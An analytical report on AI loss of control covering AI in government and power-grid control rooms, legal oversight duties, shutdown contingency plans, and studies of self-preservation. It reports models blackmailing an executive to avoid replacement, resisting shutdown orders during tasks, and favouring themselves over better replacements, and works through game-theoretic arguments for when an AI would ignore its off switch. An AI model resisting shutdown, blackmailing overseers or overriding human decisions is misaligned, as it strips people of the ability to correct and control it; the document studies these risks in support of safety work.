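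If Diella drafts the specification, sets the price limit and scores the bids under the new system, the official who signs the contract may only be confirming its choice. The head of the Eastern Region in Asimov's story is in a similar position. To test this, one could measure how often officials reject Diella's recommendation and check whether they have the time and documents to tell when they should.

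The agency that built Diella is under investigation for corruption. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money. Nobody had been indicted by August 2026, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. Diella was still associated with the scandal on its first anniversary, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

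The case shows a problem with Rama's argument. Even if nobody can bribe an AI system, people can still bribe those who write its instructions or choose its data. In the 2035 story, the AI system is the only actor, but a real system would have administrators with access to it. They could misuse its authority even if the AI were aligned, and they could also be the people best able to switch it off.

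Other governments have given AI agents office work. An *agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, often using other software. In December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration made agents available to all its employees for tasks such as managing meetings, reviewing products and supporting inspections. It made their use optional and required human oversight. In June 2026 India's Ministry of Rural Development launched a portal that uses AI in internal audits. The portal manages audits from planning to reporting, according to Prokerala's *Govt launches AI-enabled rural internal audit portal to strengthen transparency* (2026), though it isn't clear that this is an agent. Auditing is itself a safeguard. In the 2035 story, an auditor discovers that the system is acting outside the law. A government that let one AI system run both its spending and its audits would give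 up that check.

### What software already controls in the grid

Grid operators automated much of their work long before machine learning. Protection devices disconnect endangered equipment, and a program called *automatic generation control* compares the grid's frequency with its target and sends power stations new instructions every few seconds. If the frequency drops too far, automatic switches called relays cut off blocks of customers without human approval. In the large American electricity markets, optimisation software calculates about every five minutes how much each power station should generate to meet demand cheaply without overloading any line.

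That last program does almost the same job as the AI system in the 2035 story, which decides minute by minute which power stations run. People therefore gave software authority over the grid long ago, and this has not led to loss of control. Part of the reason is that engineers defined the problem the software solves, so they can check its answers and change its rules. The software can also do little beyond setting output levels and prices. It can't send an email, rewrite its own code or persuade a minister.

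A *learned model*, by contrast, gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written one by one. Grid operators use such models mainly for forecasting. ERCOT operates most of the Texas grid, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) also describes machine learning that gives control-room staff recommendations in real time. Forecasts don't control equipment, but errors in them can still cause trouble. If a model predicts demand of 60,000 megawatts and customers use 65,000, operators may have too few power stations ready and have to call on reserves.

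Engineers are also trying AI on connection studies, which check whether the grid can take a new power station or data centre. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states and Washington, DC, announced in April 2025 that it would work with Google and Tapestry, an Alphabet project, on tools to speed up these studies. Engineers usually have time to correct a mistake in a study, because years can pass before the new plant starts up.

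The newest systems are general-purpose agents based on language models. California's grid operator is piloting a language model that helps coordinate planned maintenance (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*). Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) described the pilot as a first for an American grid operator. The AI tool in Choi's *Control Room of the Future* (2026) runs on local computers and helps staff with control-room alarms. The agent in Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) goes further by running the control room's analysis programs itself before briefing the operators.

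The developers of these agents usually call them co-pilots. Argonne National Laboratory uses the word for GridMind, its research system for power system operators. *A Roadmap toward Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems* (Xie and Zhang, 2025), a talk given at ERCOT, also uses the word and describes agents that automate routine tasks while "keeping engineers in control". Marc Spieler, a manager at the chip company Nvidia, told Utility Dive that humans will remain in the loop "for now".

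| Function | Usual software | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a faulty line | Relay with fixed settings | Choose the settings in advance |
| Holding the frequency steady | Automatic generation control | Supervise it and suspend it if necessary |
| Setting power stations' output | Optimisation software | Override results when they see a problem |
| Forecasting demand, wind and sunshine | Often a learned model | Check and correct forecasts |
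| Connection studies | Simulations, with AI tools in development | Review the study and approve the connection |
| Planning maintenance and interpreting alarms | Language models and agents, mostly in pilots | Decide what to do |
| Switching lines by hand or ordering emergency load shedding | Control-room software that carries out commands | Give the order |

Learned models control some equipment directly. Tesla's Autobidder, for instance, trades electricity from large batteries and decides when they charge and discharge, within limits the owner sets. One battery can't black out a country, but thousands running the same software could make the same mistake at once. This is closer to Scenario 1 in the RAND essay than anything in a control room is, because the software gains authority through many small decisions by separate owners.

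There are also early signs of step 3. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, from OATI, which supplies the Californian pilot, describes operators who handle more data than their predecessors, often with less institutional experience. Eurelectric's account of Enline lists the loss of institutional knowledge among the problems that Enline's agent should help with. Both come from people promoting a product. If they are right, real control rooms are already short of experience and are adopting AI to fill the gap, whereas in the 2035 story the engineers retire because the AI system does their work. With the shortage coming first, it would be harder to notice that nobody is learning the job.

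### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Whether a grid assistant is dangerous depends partly on its abilities and tendencies, which nobody can measure well. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend that governments and companies act on things they can decide themselves: the system's affordances (its means of acting), its permissions (its authorizations to use them) and its deployment context (its intended use and the environment in which it works). The same model could be used in very different contexts, such as summarising emails in a bakery or alarms in a control room.

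Stix and colleagues suggest asking whether a context is high-stakes, as critical infrastructure is, and whether a failure could spread to other systems. The second question matters a great deal for grids. During the Texas blackouts of February 2021, power cuts hit facilities that supplied gas to power stations, which worsened the electricity shortage. Before granting an affordance, even one the task requires, a company should also ask what else the AI system could do with it.

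To see how the risk changes, suppose a regional control room installs an assistant based on a language model and expands its role over several years.

At first the assistant has *read-only access*. It receives measurements and alarms and summarizes them. During a storm that sets off 500 alarms, it might leave out the one about an overheating transformer. The operators still have their usual displays, so the damage depends on whether they check them. If the model runs on another company's computers, a leak could reveal sensitive details of the grid, which is a good reason to run it locally. The operators would lose only some convenience if they switched the assistant off.

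Next, the assistant starts proposing actions. It might suggest opening a line to relieve an overload without accounting for the power this would shift onto a weaker line. An operator can test the proposal in a simulation first. The assistant still has no connection to any breaker, so it can cause a blackout only by convincing a person, which may not be difficult after a year of good advice. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more affordances and permissions, but an honest assistant with a good record could get them too.

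The company then lets the assistant *act with approval*. The assistant is now linked to the breakers and sends a command once an operator clicks "confirm". Suppose it makes 200 requests in a twelve-hour shift, or one every three or four minutes, and 1% of them are wrong. If the operator catches nine out of ten mistakes, one bad command gets through about every five shifts. If the operator has come to trust the assistant and catches only half, about one gets through every shift. The approval step works as designed in both cases. With the new link, a software fault or an intruder could also send commands without approval.

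Finally, the assistant *acts alone*. A failure spreads as fast as the equipment can respond, and its size depends on which equipment the assistant controls. If it controls 50 breakers that each supply 20 megawatts, it can cut off 1,000 megawatts within seconds, roughly the average use of 800,000 American homes. A separate device could limit it to disconnecting 100 megawatts in any hour, the average use of about 80,000 homes, which would give people time to intervene. The limit would help only if the assistant could not change the device's settings.

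The move to acting with approval looks modest but probably deserves the most scrutiny. Until then, a person has to carry out every harmful action, whereas afterward the system has the technical means to do so and is held back only by a rule or an operator who may be tired. Granting the final permission may then take only a change in a settings menu. The language models and agents that grid operators have described so far mostly belong to the two earlier stages. Enline's agent runs analyses by itself, but that requires much less authority than opening a breaker.

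### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by their use and puts the strictest duties on those it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. Developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

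These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply.

The Act does not require a person to approve each action, except in a few cases such as identifying people by their faces from a distance. An assistant that acts alone could therefore comply if a trained operator could watch it and stop it. The term "safety component" covers only systems that directly protect equipment or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function, such as one that monitors pressure in a water network. A program that decides which power stations run might fall outside this definition because the grid can't work without it. In that case, the duty of human oversight would not cover the most important authority that the AI system holds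 in the 2035 scenario.

Albania is not yet an EU member, but it has promised to align its laws with the EU's, and the Commission is monitoring its progress on the AI Act, according to Context. For public administration, the Act requires human oversight only of the uses it lists, such as deciding who is entitled to benefits, and awarding public contracts is not listed. This duty is narrower than DW reported when it wrote that, in the EU, a human must sign off on every algorithm that influences public administration.

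In the United States, the most relevant rules are the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which become binding once the federal energy regulator approves them. They require control centres to fill their real-time positions with certified system operators, and they define a system operator as an individual. Grid companies must also have plans for operators to shed load by hand in an emergency and to restart the grid after a blackout, and must train staff to carry out the restart plans. These rules directly counter step 3 because they force companies to keep people who can do these jobs, though they were not written with a rogue AI in mind.

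NERC's standards do not forbid software from acting alone, and automatic generation control already does so. Its cybersecurity standards do require companies to authorise and record changes to important control software, which is hard to apply to a model that keeps changing as it learns. *AI in the Control Room*, by the training company HSI, notes that these standards were not written with self-learning systems in mind. NERC has since published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, which the American Public Power Association has summarised. NERC's standards mostly cover the high-voltage grid, so an AI system that switched power on and off in local streets would fall mainly under state regulators.

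### Whether people could take authority back

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of the work, that need weakens. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to worry about a strike. A company or country that keeps people in jobs AI can do more cheaply may fall behind its competitors. Losses of economic and political power also reinforce each other, because those who gain economic power can use it to change the laws. People could end up, in a phrase that Chin and colleagues quote from the paper, "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

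A grid company could make it more expensive every year to withdraw an AI system's authority, just through ordinary business decisions. It adopts the system and saves money, and the regulator passes the savings on to customers. The company then stops hiring engineers for work the system does well. Ten years later, it still has the right to switch the system off, but it would first have to recruit and train a new team while continuing to pay for the old system.

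Competition would put more pressure on some institutions than on others. Many grid companies are monopolies with regulated prices, so a cautious one doesn't lose customers to a reckless rival. A tax office has no rivals. The pressure in *AI 2027* is much stronger because it comes from an arms race. Competition therefore better explains dependence on AI in armies and AI companies than in the ministries and control rooms of the 2035 story, where tight budgets are a more likely cause.

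Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a different view of the timing in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the pace will depend largely on how quickly people and organisations change. Control room operators have to test new software, retrain staff and satisfy a regulator, and a better model doesn't speed up all of this. On this view, institutions would have many chances to refuse AI systems further permissions. Diella fits the argument, because a prime minister with a parliamentary majority wanted the AI system to oversee procurement, and a year later it still had no part in the process.

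Slow adoption only partly answers Kulveit and colleagues, because their argument doesn't depend on speed. If authority moves to AI systems a little each year, no single step may seem worth a veto. A veto is also useful only if there is a fallback. Ministers with the legal power to order a shutdown will hardly dare to use it if they have nobody to run the grid.

The history of grid automation suggests that operators can depend on software without losing control of it. They already rely on optimisation software and would struggle without it, but they can correct it, replace it and fall back on manual procedures for a while. Step 7 requires them to lose those abilities as well. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect a slower pace, which would help most if institutions used the time to preserve those abilities, for example by having staff regularly run the control room without AI. They also call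 society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Stix and colleagues are more pessimistic about the long run. They expect society eventually to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and authority to cause loss of control if something goes wrong. Either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could trigger that loss, so they conclude that people would have to guard against both indefinitely by limiting deployment, monitoring systems constantly and preparing emergency plans.

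### Plans for regaining control

Most of the work on emergency planning for loss of control dates from 2025 and 2026, and part of it concerns early detection. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven warning signs, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and provides a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research. At level 3, they form consistent patterns across several real deployments. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

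The scale measures what AI systems do, and only partly what they could affect. A shopping agent that often deceives its users might reach level 3 and still be easy to switch off. A grid controller that had misbehaved only in a laboratory would be at level 1, even though one failure in operation could black out a region. Governments would do better to combine the scale with a record of what each system is able and allowed to do, and to set a lower alarm threshold for systems that control infrastructure.

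*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* divides the response to a loss of control into two stages. *Containment* stops the system from operating freely by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. *Neutralization* then removes the threat before people restore those services. If the ministers in the 2035 scenario blacked out the country and restarted the grid two days later without neutralizing the system first, any copies that had survived on other computers could come back with the power, making the blackout useless.

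The best form of containment depends on the cause. Loss of control could be accidental, for example if several AI systems drive one another into a spiral faster than people can react. The paper recommends automatic circuit-breakers for such cases, like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse. An AI system that deliberately resists would adapt to a fixed response, so people would need a series of increasingly drastic measures, with authorization arranged in advance. These start with closer monitoring and isolating particular machines, then move to shutting down networks and cutting off the system's computing power, and end with shutting down critical infrastructure, including power.

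The paper warns that the last resort, losing power infrastructure, could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. It also cites a RAND analysis of other global options, which include shutting down the internet and using the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. Such a pulse could damage the grid and much of the equipment needed for recovery.

According to the paper, preparation offers more hope, because it could turn an "impossible" recovery into an "extremely costly" one. Its proposals include energy infrastructure with physical shutdown controls that only people can operate, and hardware that makes autonomous machines wait for a cryptographic authorization. With a manual switch of this kind, the cabinet in the 2035 story could have cut off the data centres without sending an order through equipment the AI system runs. The switch would have to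 exist before step 6, and people would have to test it regularly to know that it still worked.

Preparation also affects whether anyone would order a shutdown. A cabinet that expects hospitals to fail within hours will probably hesitate, which would help the AI system. The paper therefore recommends stockpiles of food and medicine and backup power supplies, so that leaders know the country could survive a shutdown. These measures would also help in an ordinary blackout, so they are easier to justify to people who think the 2035 story is far-fetched. But the Institute for Security and Technology, where Tkeshelashvili and colleagues work, found in two tabletop exercises that participants had very different ideas of what losing control of an AI system would involve. Officials who have never discussed the question would struggle to decide within a few hours whether to black out their own country.

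## Why an AI system might resist shutdown, and what tests have found

A shutdown order is much harder to carry out if the system works against it. In the 2035 story, the successor resists shutdown because it is trying to keep itself running (step 5). The usual explanation is that staying in operation helps with almost any other goal. To test whether real models would act on this reasoning, researchers since 2025 have told models that someone is about to switch them off or replace them.

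### Survival as a means to other goals

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave a reason why an AI system might resist shutdown. As *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) restates it, even a robot that is indifferent between life and death must avoid death if dying would prevent it from achieving its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, puts it more briefly, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the point more general. He argued that some things, including self-preservation, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Philosophers call this the *instrumental convergence thesis*.

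Suppose a government asks an AI system to keep electricity bills low for the next ten years. If ministers switch it off after two years and the engineers who take over do a worse job, bills rise for the other eight. A system that compares plans by their effect on bills will therefore choose one that prevents the shutdown, even if it has no fear of death.

The argument holds only if the system's goal extends beyond the moment of shutdown, the system expects a worse result if it is shut down, and it has some way to affect the decision. A system whose job ends at midnight loses nothing if people switch it off then, and one that expects an equally good replacement loses very little.

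Bostrom's thesis also concerns what would be useful to a system, not what the system will do. Robbing a bank would help with a wide range of goals, yet most people who have those goals never consider it. Thorstad (2026) makes this objection more precise in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, arguing that an AI system can have several goals at once, one of which may be to respect people's wishes, so survival can serve one goal without serving the whole set. He adds that predictions of human extinction need a stronger premise, because a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals a system might have. That point matters less for the 2035 story, where the population is alive and electricity is cheap, so a system whose only goal was low bills would have achieved it.

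### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They model an agent in a small mathematical world of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A *reward function* gives every state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward over time. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals.

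An example shows how the theorem works. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one final state forever, or stay on and then settle in any of three other states. Each of the four states has a random reward, and the agent is patient enough not to mind a short delay. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is best in one case out of four. If staying on led to 99 possible states, shutting down would be best in one out of 100.

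The proof relies on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent could reach by staying on makes staying on the best choice. In the example, every reward function that favours shutdown has three such counterparts. More generally, if one action leaves open a copy of the futures that another leaves open, plus others, most reward functions favour the first action. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) points out that this result guarantees nothing about any one policy.

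The theorem doesn't carry over easily to trained models. It covers optimal policies, which language models are not. It also counts reward functions as if each were equally likely, whereas developers choose theirs. A developer can choose from the minority that favour shutdown, for example by sharply cutting the reward whenever a system ignores a stop order. Models also don't always adopt the goal their rewards were meant to teach, as when the coin-collecting agent ran to where the coin used to be.

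Having power in Turner's sense doesn't require dominating anyone. A grid controller that keeps a spare power station in reserve has more options and therefore more power, and nobody would object to that. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that a tendency to seek this kind of power doesn't imply that agents would find it useful to disempower humanity permanently.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to make the result apply more closely to trained agents. They assumed that training fixes how an agent behaves in the situations it has met, and that every reward function consistent with this behaviour is equally likely. On this assumption, training a system to obey stop orders at 50 substations teaches it nothing about obeying them at a fifty-first. Thorstad finds this implausible, because current models apply what they have learned to new cases fairly reliably.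 He is right about ordinary cases, but an order to shut down a system that runs a country would be unlike anything in its training, and nobody could rehearse it realistically.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a middle position. It accepts that power is useful for most goals but proves that this alone can't rank all the options an agent might face. According to the paper, the argument should predict behaviour better when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Step 2 of the 2035 story creates such a chance, so the argument is much stronger for a system that controls a government and a grid than for the coding assistants and email agents that researchers have tested.

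### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a game between a robot and a person to work out when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot can take a planned action at once (disabling the switch if necessary), switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

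Suppose a robot's proposed action is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person always judges correctly, only a good action goes ahead, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The robot does better by keeping its off switch because the person knows whether the action is good and the robot doesn't.

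Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

When e is greater than one third, this falls below 4, and a robot whose only goal is the person's good does better by ignoring the person.

The threshold drops quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If it puts the probability that the action is good at 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. Resistance then has the higher expected value if the person errs more than about 2% of the time.

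| Person's error rate | Value of waiting if the robot is 80% sure (acting at once: 4) | Value of waiting if it is 99% sure (acting at once: 9.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| 33% | 4 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.9 |

A robot that is completely certain of its own judgement will wait for a person's decision only if that person never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that this can be sensible, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. An AI system that ran a country and trusted its own judgement far above the cabinet's would similarly not let ministers switch it off. It could do this without being hostile or valuing its own survival. Asimov's Machines resist their opponents for a similar reason.

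The best reply is that the system may be wrong about its own judgement. Suppose it puts the chance of a good action at 99% when the true figure is 80%, and ministers err 10% of the time. It acts at once, which is worth 4 on average, when waiting would have been worth 6.8. If its confidence is justified, waiting loses only about 0.8. Ministers can't easily tell whether it is justified. On these numbers, a rule that the system must always wait does better on average if the chance that the system is overconfident is above about 22%. This is a good reason for people to impose the rule, but it doesn't give an overconfident system a reason to follow it.

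Thorstad points out that a stop order is also evidence that an action is bad, since people rarely give one without cause. If the robot was 80% sure the action was good, an order from a person who errs 10% of the time raises the chance that it is bad from 20% to about 69%. The expected value of carrying on is then about −11, so the robot should stop. But a robot that started out 99% sure would still expect to gain about 7.5 by carrying on, because it would think the order was probably a mistake.

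Whether a system has reason to resist depends on which mistakes people make. If the person never stops a good action, waiting is never worth less than acting at once, however many bad actions get through. If the person catches every bad action but also stops more than half of the good ones, the system does better by resisting. Over-cautious overseers therefore give a well-meaning system more reason to resist than lax ones do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that the system's choice depends on only five statistics.

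Other proposals would take the decision out of this calculation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. The "non-Archimedean" utilities of the title let a designer rank one thing so far above another that no amount of the second can outweigh the first. A system that ranked obeying a stop order this way would obey even if it thought the order was mistaken. Designers would still have to train a model to have this ranking and check that it kept it.

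Elliott Thornley and colleagues have instead trained simple agents to have no preference about how long they run. These agents collect coins on a small grid, and some can press a button that lengthens the game. Thorstad objects that the agents perform worse than they could. They press the button only about half the time, even when a longer game would yield many more coins. A power grid controller with the same indifference might neglect the maintenance that keeps it running.

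The game also leaves out misalignment, because it assumes the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person. That goal makes the person's decision useful information. If a system's own goal made the action worth +10 regardless of what the person thought, waiting for permission could only lower its expected score. Uncertainty makes a system defer only if the system is trying to do what people want and is unsure what that is.

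### Tests in which a model faces replacement

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a study of 16 models from several developers. Each model handled email for a fictional company and could learn from the messages that an executive had a secret and planned to replace the model that afternoon. The researchers counted how often each model used the secret to blackmail him. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the highest rate was 96%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both reached that rate, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 80%.

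In those runs, the model might have acted because the company was about to replace it or because the company's new strategy conflicted with the goal in its instructions. Anthropic therefore ran a version with no assigned goal, in which the emails described the replacement as having the same goals as the old model. Most of the models still acted against the executive. This is some of the best evidence for a survival drive, because the work would have continued either way. But in their written reasoning, the models sometimes questioned whether the replacement really had the same goals, and sometimes simply declared self-preservation to be critical. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes.

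The scenario was also contrived. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the replacement, and the emails contained both a threat to the model and material it could use against the executive, like the opening of a thriller. But Claude Opus 4 acted against the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test, so it wasn't simply giving the testers the drama they seemed to want.

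The role assigned to a model makes a large difference to how it behaves. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on a simplified version of the scenario, and the rate fell from 65% to 11% when the instructions assigned it the role of "principal". In a variant with a different secret, combining the roles of principal and mother cut the rate from 36% to 8%. If the model had a strong and stable survival drive, a change of role should not have reduced the rate so easily. The model could still have had such a drive, though, if the roles introduced values that outweighed it.

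Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a milder test on 23 models. They asked each model whether a company should replace its AI system with one that scored slightly better on benchmarks. In each of 1,000 scenarios, the model answered twice with the same figures, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. They counted the scenarios in which it recommended the system it was playing both times.

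A model that looked only at the figures would score close to 0%. Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40%. GPT-5.2-Chat scored 61%, its predecessor GPT-5.1-Chat 20%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 3.5%. The bias was strongest when the new system was only slightly better. In those cases, the models cited switching costs when they played the old system and dismissed the same costs when they played the new one. When they judged as neutral outsiders, their verdicts were closer to the ones they gave as the new system, so most of the bias came from playing the old system.

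Even so, the score captures choices and not motives, as Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge. A lawyer who argues for whichever client has hired her would score 100% without caring about either client. Several changes to the wording also moved the score a great deal. An instruction to accept replacement cut it from 77% to 32% for Qwen3-30B, and from 33% to 3% for the version trained to reason at length. Describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one also lowered the score. A low score isn't always a good sign. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with worse benchmark results, which looks more like excessive deference than good judgement.

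Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models also acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human concern for others or have a general aversion to harming other agents. A survival drive alone wouldn't explain this behaviour, so some of the apparent self-preservation in other tests may also have a broader cause.

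*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of self-preservation. The studies of self-preservation were few or covered narrow situations, and the review rated none of the 19 highly on whether its results would hold in real use.

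### Tests in which the order comes during a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

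These models had instructions to finish a task and none to accept a shutdown, so the high rates are not very surprising. When Palisade added an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told that shutdown came first even if it interfered with the task, and in 2% when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

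Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explain much of the result. They ran a similar but stricter test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini complied in 7% of runs when not told to allow shutdown and in 84% when told to. When the researchers specified that shutdown took priority over the task and explained how to comply, Gemini did so in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time when they added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini.

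In another version, the shutdown order arrived only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied in every run, which is hard to reconcile with a strong survival drive that wouldn't disappear once the maths was finished. Gemini's written reasoning also suggested that it often treated the warning as part of a puzzle. In 89% of the failures that remained after the simpler instruction to allow shutdown, the reasoning included the idea that the message might be part of the real challenge.

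The reply is convincing for the models it covers, but the DeepMind researchers didn't test Grok 4, the model on which Palisade's clearer instructions had worked least well. A perfect record over 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. More importantly, the clear instruction may have outweighed Gemini's reason to resist without removing it, since a shutdown would still stop it from finishing the task. If so, a system might resist in any situation that its developers didn't foresee and so wrote no instruction for.

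The newest results cover models from 2026. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a shutdown request into recordings of AI agents working on software tasks and observed what each model did next. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, one of which consisted of real developers' sessions. They used six wordings of the request and ten positions per task, for a total of 63,000 trials.

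Earlier tests had given models no way to check who was asking them to stop. An agent that reads files and web pages will sometimes come across text planted by an attacker, so a message ordering it to stop could be a trick. Biyani and colleagues therefore provided a tool that confirmed whether a request came from the authorised operator. They also ran two of the collections without the tool. In 32 further runs per model, they planted a false request in the data, so stopping was the wrong response.

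| Model | Didn't comply on SWE-bench Verified, with tool / without | Didn't comply on Terminal-Bench 2, with tool / without | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% / 8.7% | 11.7% / 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% / 16.0% | 8.5% / 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% / 11.0% | 3.9% / 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% / 6.7% | 1.1% / 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
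| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.4% / 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% / 0.3% | 0.3% / 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% / 3.7% | 0.0% / 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the tool, Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23% of genuine requests on Terminal-Bench 2, but it also ignored 31 of the 32 false ones. With the tool, it obeyed every genuine request on that benchmark. Its apparent resistance was probably mostly caution about the source. A grid controller needs the same caution, since a saboteur could otherwise black out a city by sending it a message. The designers of Colossus also worried about saboteurs, but they left out the off switch. Requiring a signed order keeps the switch and restricts who can use it.

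In the real developers' sessions, models failed to comply with 1.4% of requests overall, and about three fifths of those failures came even after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models gave finishing or submitting their work first as a reason. Kimi K3 treated a warning that its budget was almost used up, which included an order to stop, as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-bench Verified, models gave no reason for about half of the failures.

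Compliance also depended on the wording and the setting. Qwen failed to comply with 18% of plain requests to stop in the developers' sessions. In every collection, the failure rate was lowest when the message announced that the team had cancelled the task. This may be because a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish.

### Telling the explanations apart

A model could fail to shut down for at least four reasons. It could have a *survival drive*, which is a goal of staying in operation for its own sake. Survival could also be an *instrumental goal*, meaning that the model tries to stay in operation because doing so helps it achieve something else. In *role-play*, the model continues a story or solves a puzzle in which resistance seems to be expected. In *plain task pursuit*, it keeps working on its task without trying to protect itself. Each explanation predicts different conditions under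 which the resistance should end.

| Explanation | What should end the resistance |
|---|---|
| Survival drive | Only a stronger goal or instruction |
| Instrumental goal | Finishing the task, or knowing that someone else will finish it |
| Role-play | A different role, or a situation that no longer resembles a story or puzzle |
| Plain task pursuit | A clear instruction that stopping comes before the task |

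Researchers can distinguish a strong survival drive from the other explanations fairly well by removing the task. When the DeepMind team sent the shutdown order after the maths problems, the resistance disappeared. In a similar test, Anthropic removed the assigned goal and promised an equivalent replacement, but most models still resisted. The results don't contradict each other, because they concern different models and situations. Together they suggest that any survival drive in current models is weak or depends heavily on context.

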